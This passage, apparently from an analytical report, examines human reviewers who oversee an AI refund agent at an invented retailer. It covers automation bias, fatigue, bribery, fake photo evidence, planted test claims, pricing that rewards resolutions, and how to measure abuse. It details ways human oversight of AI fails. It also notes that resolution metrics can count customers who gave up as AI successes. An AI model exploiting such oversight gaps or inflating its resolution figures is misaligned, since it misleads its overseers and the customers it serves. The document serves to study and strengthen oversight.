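All three research teams agree that people appreciate good news more from a person than from a machine. Yalcin and colleagues attribute this to people feeling flattered when another person recognizes their merits. Telling customers that staff merely oversee the algorithm did little to recover the lost goodwill. The retailer can use this finding with the 360 honest customers it flags each day. A reviewer who clears a claim should personally tell the customer that he has looked at it and approved the refund, which may make up for some of the wait.

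### What the reviewer may decide

If people expect flexibility from a person, a reviewer with no authority to change the decision is an especially bad choice for delivering a refusal, because he raises the customer's hopes and then repeats what the agent told her. In contrast, the Taobao worker who found the missing service fee could send the money during the same chat, and the customer thanked him.

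Reviewers should at least be able to approve a refund, refuse it, ask for the goods back or offer a replacement. The retailer might let them decide cases up to $400 alone and require a supervisor's approval above that. The reviewer can get this approval in the background while staying with the customer, which avoids a second transfer.

Exceptions to the policy need a budget. A reviewer who can refund a customer on day 32 will prevent some pointless arguments, but if each of the seven reviewers made two $80 exceptions a day, those exceptions would cost up to $1,120, slightly more than the $990 the retailer gains daily by reviewing flagged requests. Reviewers should grant exceptions because of the circumstances, such as a hospital stay, not because a customer keeps insisting.

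The reviewer's decision should also bind the agent and the other reviewers unless the customer brings new evidence. The reviewer therefore has to record his reason with the order. Otherwise a fraudster could try a more lenient colleague, and an honest customer whose promised refund didn't arrive might have to prove her case again.

### Specialists or mixed roles

Alibaba's workers supervised the agent and also answered ordinary chats. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* suggests that specialized supervisors might notice frustration sooner and take over more willingly. But they would spend all day with customers the agent had already annoyed, and without ordinary chats they could lose touch with customers' problems. Tuck School of Business quotes Lu as asking "who wants that?" She recommends extra training, incentives and recognition for anyone who does the job.

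Mixed roles helped slightly at Taobao. Among workers with the agent, ratings rose by 0.091 points on the ordinary chats they still handled themselves, and those chats became 1.8% shorter. The workers also switched away from these chats a little less often and spent about six seconds less elsewhere during each one, apparently because the agent had taken over some of their other work.

That gain is small, but it applied to 94% of chats, while the loss of 0.412 points applied to only 6%. Weighted by volume, the gain was more than three times the loss, although the overall rise in ratings was small enough that it could be due to chance. If both effects stayed the same size as the agent took on more work, they would cancel out once the agent handled about 18% of chats. The invented retailer's agent handles every refund request first, so the retailer can't count on ordinary chats to make up for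 poor handoffs. The experiment had no group of specialists, so nobody knows whether specialists would have rescued more of the frustrated customers.

For a team of seven, mixed roles are safer than two fixed teams, which would lengthen the waits, as the staffing example showed. Reviewers who see only flagged claims may also start to suspect every customer, even though four in five of those claims are honest. The retailer could have everyone take both requests for help and flagged claims, limit how many angry customers one person gets in a row, and let one or two experienced reviewers advise on suspected fraud alongside their usual work.

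A larger retailer might have enough cases to keep a fraud team busy. It should still rotate people through ordinary service, partly because expertise is hard to rebuild. According to the Tuck School of Business, the payments company Klarna replaced most of its customer service representatives with AI in 2024, then had to bring people back when the AI struggled with complex problems.

Whichever structure the retailer chooses, it should avoid Alibaba's scheme of paying reviewers a fixed amount per case for these cases. Reviewers paid this way earn more by closing cases quickly, and approving a false claim is usually quicker than questioning it. Hourly pay, with a bonus based on a supervisor's check of a few decisions, would give a reviewer a reason to spend ten minutes on the customer who has already gone through seven exchanges without a resolution.

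## Making the human review a real check

A reviewer who joins promptly with a complete record can still approve a false claim. In this example, the risk score selects all 500 of the retailer's daily handoffs, with random audits left out to keep the numbers round. As before, one in five is abusive, so reviewers see 400 honest requests and 100 of the day's 200 abusive ones. The table compares two catch rates, both with false refusals at 5%.

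| | Catch rate 70% | Catch rate 30% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requests reviewed | 500 | 500 |
| Abusive requests stopped | 70 | 30 |
| Honest customers refused | 20 | 20 |
| Daily gain or loss | $1,100 gain | $2,100 loss |

The last row uses the earlier costs of reviewers' time, waiting and false refusals. At those costs, the reviews lose money if the catch rate is below about 56%.

A manager would find little warning in the retailer's records. Both days show 500 handoffs, 500 human decisions and similar waits. Refusals fall from 90 to 50, but the manager could easily conclude that customers had become more honest.

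### When the AI has already suggested an answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and overlook evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram was shown with a rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

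When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and the share for very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. If the retailer's 70% catch rate fell in the same proportion when the agent recommended paying a false claim, new reviewers would catch about 17% of those claims and veterans about 39%.

A wrong suggestion is harder to reject when it comes with evidence that seems to support it. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, then showed them an AI's answer with its sources and let them revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when the physician was right and the AI was wrong, physicians kept their correct answer in only 8 of 23 cases if the sources seemed to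 support the AI, compared with 23 of 25 if they didn't. A refund agent that attaches a delivery scan and a photograph to a mistaken recommendation could mislead a reviewer in the same way.

People also miss problems that the software doesn't flag. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with an AI agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a mistake that the automatic checks did not detect. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed the mistake in only 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases they got wrong, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Reviewers face much the same problem when a false refund claim passes every automated check, and asking them how sure they are won't reveal that they missed it.

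### Rare fraud and repeated approvals

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier experiments found rarity alone could raise the share of missed targets from 10% to between 30% and 40%. Experts such as radiologists and airport security officers are susceptible too. People can still tell a target from a harmless item, but they demand more evidence before reporting a target.

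Caruso and colleagues count any rate from 1% to 30% as low, so even the flagged claims, 20% of which are abusive, fall in that range. The random audits are more worrying because only about 1.2% of the claims in them are abusive.

The effect tends to be stronger when people learn after each decision whether they were right, and several experiments without feedback found no effect. Refund reviewers will hear complaints from honest customers they wrongly refuse, but not from fraudsters they wrongly pay. This lopsided feedback probably pushes them toward approval, though none of these experiments involved refunds.

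The clearest figures on fatigue come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code is a programming agent that used to ask its user's permission before many actions. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use it and replaced one permission request per session with an obviously dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. These figures may exaggerate how careless people are, because Anthropic was arguing for replacing these approvals with an automated check and the testers weren't risking their own projects.

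Each of the retailer's seven reviewers decides about 71 cases a day and would go past 50 in the afternoon. But a six-minute refund review is different from a prompt that someone can dismiss in a second. Anthropic also reports that users reject 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that people check substantial requests more carefully. A supervisor who approves large refunds with one click is more prone to this fatigue than the reviewer who talks to the customer.

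Asking less often may not be enough to make people careful. In Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 34 people had to approve or reject every action an AI assistant proposed during a simulated day. They approved 40.3% of the actions that went beyond their instructions, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Another 35 people first wrote their own rules for when the assistant should ask. They got an average of 10.9 requests instead of 18, but approved 66.8% of the unauthorized actions they saw. The two groups didn't see exactly the same requests, so the rules may not have caused the whole difference. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time.

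### Pay per case and fading skill

A reviewer paid $2 per case makes $20 an hour if he spends six minutes on each and $40 if he spends three. Alibaba's experiment can't show how much per-case pay reduces effort, because every worker had the same pay scheme.

There is better evidence that people correct less when correcting is more work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's annotations and corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra effort. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), apparently an account of the same experiment, adds that people who disliked AI changed more annotations, including some that were already right, but were more accurate overall. Refund reviewers usually have to do more work to refuse a request than to approve it, because they have to explain a refusal and perhaps argue about it. If they are paid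 per case, that extra work lowers their hourly earnings.

Reviewers can also lose the skill they need. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automating routine work leaves people to step in when the machine fails, but takes away the practice that prepares them for it. A reviewer who never handles routine refunds may forget what a typical faulty product looks like.

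In the programming experiment, self-described beginners fixed 17% of the hidden mistakes, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. The figures show the value of skill but not how fast people lose it, because Dissanayake and colleagues did not follow anyone over time. One participant in their earlier interviews did say that his or her coding skills were "getting rusty."

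### Photographs and receipts made by AI

A dishonest customer can now use AI to fake a photo of broken headphones. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) tested whether 136 people without forensic training could recognize AI-made evidence. Each person saw ten real pictures of things like damaged goods, spoiled food, parcels and receipts, and ten AI-generated pictures based on descriptions of real ones.

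Excluding the pictures they were unsure about, they judged 64.8% correctly. They caught 93% of the fakes from the weakest generator, but did no better than guessing on those from the two strongest. They also called 35.8% of the real pictures fake, and for real receipts the rate was 51.3%. A reviewer with the same error rate who refused claims because a photograph looked fake would turn away about 143 of the day's 400 honest customers instead of 20.

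*We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) reports another experiment, in which 165 people judged deliberately difficult pictures correctly 54% of the time. A reviewer might do somewhat better, because Tan and colleagues' participants could not zoom in and neither group had an order record to compare with the picture. But looking longer is unlikely to help much. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, the fastest fifth of answers were 72% correct and the slowest fifth 61%, probably because people spent longest on pictures they couldn't decide about.

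AI models made the opposite error. None of the four that Tan and colleagues tested called a real picture fake, but on average they caught only 5.9% of the fakes from one of the strongest generators. An alert was therefore good evidence of forgery, but the lack of one was almost no evidence that a picture was real. Newer models may detect more, and newer generators may produce better fakes. The test also had only 200 real pictures, so a model with a 1% false alarm rate could have flagged none of them. That rate would produce 98 false alarms a day across the retailer's 9,800 honest requests.

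For *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people who had worked as merchants and 13 who had worked at e-commerce platforms. Many Chinese platforms refund cheap or perishable goods without requiring customers to return them, so a picture may be the only evidence. Merchants ask for more context, such as videos from several angles, but customers often refuse, and proving a forgery can cost more than the product is worth.

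The retailer can ask for the $80 headphones back instead of judging the picture. When goods can't be returned, as with spoiled food, the reviewer should look for facts outside the picture, such as whether the batch number matches the order or whether other customers complained about the same delivery. The reviewer should not refuse a claim just because a photograph looks odd.

### Pressure and bribes

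A handoff also gives a dishonest customer a person to try to persuade. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026) compared people and AI models as investment advisers. Under sustained pressure from the investor, people withheld between 16% and 26% of their warnings about high-risk offers, while the AI models withheld almost none. People withheld warnings about as often when the investor wasn't described as eager to invest, so persuasion may not be the reason. Even so, a fraudster whom the AI agent has refused may find the human reviewer easier to convince.

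Reviewers can also take bribes. Weiss and Roberts (2025) reported in Fortune that criminals had bribed overseas support workers at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, to hand over customer records. The breach affected tens of thousands of people, and Coinbase expected it to cost as much as $400 million. According to Insurance Journal's *Coinbase Says Bribed Workers Leaked Data to Hacker* (2025), the company had already dismissed support workers for collecting information they didn't need, but it connected these incidents only when the attacker demanded $20 million. Bloomberg's *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (2025) reported that Coinbase's chief executive announced the arrest of a former support worker in India in December 2025.

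The Coinbase workers sold data rather than approvals, but a refund reviewer could sell either. A false $80 claim brings a fraudster $24 on average if the reviewer is honest and $80 if the reviewer is bribed, so the fraudster and the reviewer have an extra $56 to share. On a $400 claim, they have $280. The retailer can make bribery less useful by assigning cases at random, since one bribed reviewer in a team of seven would receive only about a seventh of the fraudster's claims. It can also show reviewers only the records of the customer they are serving and investigate anyone who tries to look up others.

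### Ben Green's objection

If human review is this unreliable, requiring it could do harm, as Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He writes that policymakers have made human oversight central to regulating government algorithms on the untested assumption that people can do it effectively, and he argues that they mostly can't. The requirement then makes a flawed algorithm look acceptable because a person is nominally in charge, and it lets the agency and the supplier avoid responsibility for the harm. Green wants agencies to show in advance that the algorithm is appropriate and that the proposed oversight works.

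Green sees similar problems at online platforms. He told the Financial Times that overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule (Hindi, 2025). A retailer could create the same problem if it announces that people review disputed refunds but never fixes the agent that wrongly refuses them. Where the law requires human intervention, a reviewer who approves everything the agent proposes may make the retailer look compliant without helping anyone.

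*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks, and that researchers have only begun to study how people oversee AI in their real work. This is a fair criticism of most of the experiments described here. It means that reviewers might do better in practice, but not that they do.

A better reply to Green is that reviewers don't have to be very good to be worth having. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study kept their correct answer in 31 of the 48 cases where the AI contradicted it with a wrong one. The retailer's reviewers only need to catch 56% of the abuse they see to cover their costs. Customers whom the agent wrongly refuses also need someone to appeal to. This reply works only if the retailer knows its reviewers' catch rate and changes the process when the rate is too low. Green is right about companies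 that treat having a human reviewer as evidence that the review works.

### Slipping known cases into the queue

The retailer can measure the catch rate by planting false claims. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends testing people who approve an AI agent's actions this way, with software that blocks the planted action before it takes effect. It also suggests recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers reject or edit a proposal. If people approve everything as a formality, the agent has more autonomy than the company's policy specifies.

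Suppose the retailer plants ten false claims a day, which take reviewers an hour in total to check, at a cost of $50. After 30 days it has 300 results, enough to estimate a 70% catch rate to within about five percentage points. Each reviewer will have seen only about 43 planted claims, so the estimate of an individual's catch rate could easily be off by 14 points. The retailer should also plant some honest claims with awkward details, to detect reviewers who score well by refusing too many people.

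Planted cases can improve vigilance as well as measure it. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students look for a letter T among misshapen Ls. A T appeared in 10% of the ordinary displays. When the researchers added 50 displays that always contained a T to the 250 ordinary ones, and pointed out that T after each answer, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. False alarms stayed below about 2%. Airports already do something similar by inserting images of fake weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags.

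The improvement seems to come from people expecting more targets, and it depends on how closely the planted targets resemble the real ones. Fake claims about missing parcels may therefore do little to help reviewers notice doctored receipts. The retailer should base its tests on tricks it has recently found, perhaps through random audits, and keep changing the tests.

The ten planted claims a day would raise the share of false claims in the queue from 20% to about 22%, which is probably too little to change what reviewers expect. To match the share that Becker and colleagues planted, the retailer would need 100 a day, which would cost $500 a day. The retailer would recover that cost if the planted claims raised the catch rate by a little over six percentage points.

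The effect of an alert may also be brief. In the programming experiment, people fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes that came right after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a faultless task came in between. These numbers are small, but they are a reason to spread the tests through the day rather than hold one training session a month. Participants fixed 28% of hidden mistakes in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their first-round results. Practice may explain part of that gain.

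Test cases are easiest to plant among held refunds, because a reviewer decides those from written records. For a live chat, the retailer would need somebody to play the customer. The retailer should tell reviewers that some claims are tests, but not which ones.

### Deciding before the AI's suggestion appears

Another remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research showing that this reduces overreliance. It doesn't eliminate the problem, though. In a study by Chanda and colleagues, the physicians all recorded an answer first and still abandoned 15 of 23 correct answers when the AI's sources looked convincing.

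Pathologists did better in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026). They estimated the share of tumor cells in a sample, then saw an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of an important threshold 67 times. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and created one in 38. The 7% rate of harmful switches is low partly because the total includes assessments where the AI was right. Neither experiment had a group that saw the AI's answer immediately, so we can't tell from them how much it helped to make a judgment first.

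For refunds, the reviewer's screen could show the delivery scan, the photograph and the earlier claims from the start, but withhold the risk score and any recommendation until he has chosen "approve," "refuse" or "need more information." This also protects honest customers, because a high score could make a reviewer suspicious of someone who is probably telling the truth. The retailer can then check the cases where a reviewer changed his decision after seeing the score or recommendation. If most of those changes were for the worse, it should stop showing him this information.

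### A second reviewer for large sums

If either of two reviewers can refuse a claim, each catches 70% of false claims, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch 91%. But false refusals rise from 5% to almost 10%. Using the earlier costs, for a claim with a 20% chance of abuse, a second review of an approval saves more than it costs when the refund is above about $190.

Two reviewers tend to miss the same things, especially if both trust the same forged photograph or AI summary. Becker and colleagues report that experiments in which two people search for rare targets have produced mixed results. If the second reviewer caught only 35% of the false claims that the first had missed, the threshold would rise to about $380, close to the $400 above which the retailer already requires a supervisor's approval.

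The supervisor should therefore examine the evidence without seeing the first reviewer's reasoning. The retailer can include some refused claims in the supervisor's pile, so he can't assume a colleague has approved everything in it. This would also correct some false refusals.

### Time and pay

Careful review takes time. In the programming experiment, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the hidden mistake and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The longer figure includes time spent fixing the code, so the difference overstates the extra time needed to find a mistake. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure increased the size of the errors from harmful switches but not how often those switches happened.

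If the retailer gave reviewers eight minutes per case instead of six, seven reviewers could barely keep up with 50 handoffs an hour, and the average wait would rise to about 21 minutes. Nine reviewers would bring it back to about one minute. The two additional reviewers would cost $1,000 a day, so the longer reviews would have to raise the catch rate by about 13 percentage points to cover that cost. It may be cheaper to use the extra time only for claims that a phone call or a check with the carrier could settle.

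*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum workload for each reviewer. When requests exceed it, the company should add reviewers, slow the system down or pause less important work rather than let reviewers rush. A better display might save time but may not improve decisions. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display of an AI agent's work helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

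Paying reviewers for accuracy would remove the incentive to rush, but the retailer has to count both the false claims they approve and the honest claims they refuse. If it rewards only the false claims they catch, they can earn the bonus by refusing everybody. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) reports a similar problem with feedback. When people were falsely told that they were missing cancers in mammograms, they missed fewer but raised more false alarms. Signing a pledge helped people find letters but not cancers, so a retailer shouldn't expect much from asking reviewers to promise to be careful.

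A monthly bonus based on 43 planted claims would also reward luck, because a reviewer who catches 70% on average could score from about 56% to 84% in a given month. The retailer could pay the bonus to the whole team, or base individual bonuses on results over a longer period and a supervisor's assessment of some decisions.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests reserving some decisions for people to keep reviewers in practice. The 50 random audits could do this if reviewers worked through each one from the beginning, without the AI agent's summary. Reviewers would also see what ordinary claims look like, which should make them less suspicious of honest customers.

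### What one reviewer may grant alone

Limits on a reviewer's authority contain the damage when other checks fail. The $400 limit on a single refund still allows large losses, since a reviewer who approved 71 refunds a day at that amount would pay out $28,400. A reviewer normally approves about 59 refunds a day averaging $80, or roughly $4,700 in total. If the retailer required a supervisor's approval once a reviewer's daily total reached $6,000, most days would be unaffected, but a bribed or deceived reviewer could not pay out more than that without a supervisor.

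The limit should cover refunds, store credits, replacement goods and changes to a customer's payment details. It should also cover a reviewer's power to overturn refusals, because that is what a fraudster would bribe a reviewer to do. None of the experiments described here tested such limits, and the amounts are a matter of judgment. If the amounts are too low, supervisors will get so many routine requests that they start approving them without checking.

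## Measuring whether abuse fell and ordinary users stayed

In spring 2025 the US Social Security Administration tightened its checks on people who phoned to change the bank account for their benefits. According to Nextgov/FCW's *SSA changes phone fraud policies after finding very little fraud* (2025), in four weeks new tools flagged more than 20,000 Social Security numbers after requests failed a security measure. Up to 72% of the people flagged did not resubmit their request. A spokesperson called this "a strong indicator that many attempts may not have been legitimate," and the agency estimated that it had saved $19.9 million. But Nextgov/FCW points out that it isn't clear whether these people were fraudsters or beneficiaries who gave up.

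Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had suggested the opposite test. Fortune (2025) quotes him proposing to stop payments and listen, because "whoever screams is the one stealing." If officials accept both ideas, they will treat both silence and complaint as signs of guilt, and honest people will have no way to show their innocence.

When refund requests fall after a retailer adds human review, the missing requests may likewise have come from abusers or from honest customers. The share of requests that are abusive can also be misleading. If review drives away a quarter of both the abusers and the honest customers at the invented retailer, abuse still makes up 2% of requests.

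### Chats that end without a person

Companies often report the share of conversations that AI finishes alone. Tutova's *Zendesk CEO says AI is already doing up to 90%* (2026) reports this share for customer service at Zendesk, which sells customer service software. Intercom's *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026) reports an average of 67% for companies that use its agent, Fin.

A company can raise this figure by making its service worse. Suppose that 150 customers a day ask for a person, in addition to the 500 requests the retailer already sends to reviewers. The AI agent then finishes 93.5% of conversations alone. If the retailer hides the option to ask for a person and 100 of those customers give up, the figure rises to 94.5%.

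Intercom's AI agent, Fin, can count customers who gave up as successes. A conversation counts as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped, or leaves without asking for more help. Sher, in *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, confirms that this includes a customer who is frustrated with the answer and leaves. It can even include a customer who asks for a person, if the company has set Fin to collect more information first and the customer stops replying at that point. Intercom also states that it doesn't charge when a customer explicitly asks for a human, which is hard to reconcile with that rule. It cancels the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for help, but the charge stands if the customer gives up and doesn't return.

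### How pricing affects the wish to hand off

These definitions also determine what many companies pay. Fin costs $0.99 per resolution, and Intercom charges nothing if the customer asks for a person or Fin hands over because it detects frustration. Sierra's *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* describes a similar policy, with no charge for escalated cases "in most cases." At Fin's list price, the 150 customers who ask for a person would cost Intercom about $150 a day in revenue, out of a bill of more than $9,000. That gives Intercom a weak incentive to avoid handoffs, but it also designs the default handoff rules for thousands of companies.

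The retailer has a stronger incentive to avoid handoffs, because a resolution costs it $0.99 and a reviewer costs $5. Sierra argues that this kind of pricing aligns its interests with its clients'. It does align them on handoffs, but customers who need a person are not party to the contract.

Pricing per resolution can also reward leniency toward abusers. A fraudster who gets his $80 may thank the agent and leave, which counts as a confirmed resolution. If the agent refuses and he demands a person, the seller earns nothing. There is no evidence that sellers make their agents lenient for this reason, but a retailer could ask for a contract under which it doesn't pay for a resolution if it later finds that the refund claim was false.

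In March 2026, Intercom began charging for some handoffs. When a procedure the retailer wrote ends in a handoff, such as collecting the evidence for a flagged refund and passing it to a reviewer, Intercom charges $0.99, the same as for a resolution, so it has no financial reason to discourage that review. Intercom still earns nothing when a customer asks for a person, so it still has a financial reason to discourage appeals.

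Other ways of charging also have problems. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) notes that charging by the amount of text can encourage an agent to be wordy, and a subscription can encourage it to cut costs by lowering quality.

PYMNTS reported in October that Zendesk "no longer charges for conversations a human finishes." This is accurate, but the change is not new. Under Zendesk's pricing from July 2024, conversations that the software transferred to a live agent already didn't count as automated resolutions. Before that, Zendesk charged for some of its bots by the number of monthly users, so "no longer" is correct only in comparison with that older pricing.

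Zendesk has changed how it treats customer silence since 2024. At first, a chatbot's answer followed by 72 hours of silence could count as a resolution. Zendesk later added a language model to check whether the customer in each conversation got a satisfactory answer. Since May 18, 2026, Zendesk has sorted conversations into three tiers. It charges for "verified" resolutions, which pass this check, but not for "contained" ones, in which the customer went silent and the conversation failed the check. Conversations that a person finishes are also free.

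Zendesk's check is better evidence than silence alone, although Zendesk both runs the check and sends the bill. Its new Unlimited plans, announced in November, keep this arrangement. The check also can't reveal much about abuse, because a model that reads only the conversation will classify a convincing false claim as satisfactorily resolved.

### Claims whose truth nobody learns

A retailer learns whether a claim was false only if somebody examines it. Claims that the agent pays appear legitimate in the records, and those that customers abandon never get a decision. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. A version of it occurs in basketball, where the NBA reviews refereeing in the last two minutes of games but, according to *Missed Fouls under Selective Review* (2026), reveals only the missed fouls it considers material.

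*Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) studies the problem in insurance, where companies usually investigate the claims that their software ranks as riskiest. In the paper's simulations, software that learned only from those claims could remain wrong about what fraud looks like. It learned correctly when the insurer picked claims at random, with riskier claims more likely to be picked. The paper supports this with simulations and a conjecture rather than a general proof.

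Statistical corrections are harder when reviewers know things the records leave out. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) discusses judges who see more than the data available to an algorithm. Similarly, a refund reviewer may refuse a claim because the customer hesitated on the phone. If so, the refused claims differ from the approved ones in ways the retailer can't reconstruct later.

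### Audits, follow-up and appeals

Random audits show how much abuse the risk score misses, but the retailer has to weight them correctly. Each day its reviewers examine 450 flagged requests and 50 random ones from the other 9,550. They catch about 63 abusive requests, or 12.7% of the 500. This is far above the true rate of 2% because most of the 500 were flagged as risky.

Each random audit represents 191 requests. Over 30 days, reviewers catch about 12 abusive claims in 1,500 audits, which implies about 76 a day among all unflagged requests. Because reviewers catch only 70% of the abuse they see, the retailer divides by 0.7 and gets 109. The same correction raises the 63 catches among flagged requests to 90, for a total of 199, close to the true 200. But because the 109 is based on only 12 catches, the actual figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 55 to 190.

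The retailer also has to verify that each refusal was correct, for example by checking with the carrier, because false refusals can outnumber correct ones when abuse is this rare.

AI can reduce the human checking this kind of measurement requires. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that a language model's quality scores alone can't reliably identify the better of two service designs, because the model may be biased toward one of them. For instance, it might favor quick handoffs even if they create more work later. Averaging only the cases that people check can also give the wrong answer. The paper's method scores every case by AI, sends some to people with a known probability, and weights the results accordingly. In a test on support tickets, it chose the best model in all 40 trials with 90% fewer human audits. However, the method assumes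 the human audit is correct, which is reasonable for sorting tickets but not for detecting lies.

Auditors should judge claims without knowing what the agent decided. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) gives a similar rule for checking AI labels on job advertisements. Someone judging whether a job is remote should not see the pay, because knowing it may make them more likely to call better-paid jobs remote.

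To learn why people abandoned their requests, the retailer has to contact a random sample of them. It could start with the conversations in Zendesk's "contained" tier. If the retailer writes to 300 people, 120 reply, and 100 of those have valid claims, then the share of all 300 with valid claims is between 33%, if none of the other 180 had one, and 93%, if all of them did. Delivery records can narrow this range even when people don't reply. The Social Security Administration could have learned more from a few hundred such inquiries than from knowing that 72% stayed silent.

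Appeals reveal false refusals, but only those that customers contest. Reviewers wrongly refuse about 18 of the 360 honest customers flagged each day. If a third of the 18 appeal and win, the records will show only six of the mistakes. The retailer should record the result of every appeal and the reason for it, and recheck a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed.

### A test for the retailer

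Suppose the retailer wants to know whether announcing and carrying out human review reduces abuse from 2% of requests to 1.5%. That would mean 50 fewer abusive requests a day, worth up to $4,000. It could compare customers under the new policy with others under the old one, and audit a random sample from each group, or arm. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two abuse rates, the number of audits it needs in each arm is

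*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 gives the test at most a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none. The 0.84 gives it 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. With rates of 2% and 1.5%, *n* is about 10,800 per arm. At $5 per audit, auditing both arms costs about $108,000.

That figure assumes that audits always find the truth. Ordinary refund reviews are less accurate, so the test needs more of them.

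| Quality of the audits | Audits per arm | Total cost at $5 each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always correct | 10,800 | $108,000 |
| Miss 30% of abuse, but never call an honest claim false | 15,500 | $155,000 |
| Miss 30% of abuse and call 2% of honest claims false | 42,000 | $420,000 |

Rechecking every claim that an auditor calls false is therefore well worth the effort, because it moves the retailer from the last row to roughly the middle one. Larger effects also need much smaller samples. With perfect audits, detecting a fall from 2% to 1% would take only about 2,300 per arm.

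Randomly choosing which requests get human review would not measure deterrence. People deciding whether to lie don't know if their request will be reviewed, so they respond to the overall chance of review they expect. Both arms would therefore contain the same share of abusers, even if the policy had deterred half of them. Comparing the arms can show only how many false claims reviewers catch.

The retailer instead has to give whole groups of customers a consistent policy for long enough that they learn to expect it. It could vary the policy by region, by group of linked accounts or over alternating periods. There are many account groups to compare, but abusers in different groups can share information online. Alternating periods put everybody under the same policy at once, but customers may still expect that policy after the retailer switches it off, and holidays or a passing fad can distort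 the comparison. Regions probably limit word of mouth best, at least among opportunists.

Delivery areas differ in how much abuse they have, which raises the number of audits needed. If their abuse rates vary with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, the retailer needs about 13,000 perfect audits per arm with 100 areas in each arm, about 18,000 with 40, and about 50,000 with 20. With 15 or fewer, no number of audits would be enough, because chance differences between areas could hide the effect. Measuring abuse in each area before the test would help, because the retailer could then adjust for lasting differences between areas.

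The retailer could divide the country into 200 delivery areas and give a random half of them the new policy for 12 weeks. It would assign each account to an area by its address at the start and exclude data from the first two weeks, while people learn what to expect. Each day, it would audit about 370 settled requests without contacting the customers, so that the audits themselves don't deter anyone. The audits would require about four extra reviewers and cost about $130,000, roughly a month of the hoped-for savings. The retailer should count abusive requests per 1,000 orders as well as per 1,000 refund requests, so that a fall in honest requests can't distort the result.

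The same test has to show whether honest customers stayed. People who decide not to ask for a refund leave no request to audit, but the retailer knows about some valid claims from other sources, such as parcels the carrier reports as lost. If 90% of customers with lost parcels normally ask for a refund but only 85% do under the new policy, the policy is driving honest people away. Detecting that drop would take about 700 lost parcels per arm, before allowing for differences between areas. Afterward, the retailer should refund the customers who never asked. It can also compare how much customers in the two arms buy over the next few months.

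Before the test starts, the retailer should decide how large a loss of honest customers would make it abandon the policy. Otherwise, a manager who sees abuse fall may find reasons to overlook that loss.

### Abuse that moves elsewhere

A fall in false refund claims is worth less if abusers switch to store credits, replacement items or disputes with their bank. If the retailer stops 50 false refunds a day but false credits rise by 20 and false bank disputes by 15, the net reduction is 15 a day. At $80 each, that saves $1,200 a day rather than $4,000. The test should add up every payment, credit and replacement for which no goods came back.

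A useless policy can look effective if abuse moves between areas. Suppose each arm of the test starts with 100 abusive requests a day, and 25 move from the areas with the new policy to those without it, perhaps because a fraudster opens an account at a friend's address. The test then shows 40% less abuse under the new policy (75 requests against 125), although the retailer still receives 200 in total. An unexpected rise in the areas under the old policy would be a warning sign, but it could also reflect a general trend. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey in which 57% of merchants said refund and policy abuse had increased over the past year.

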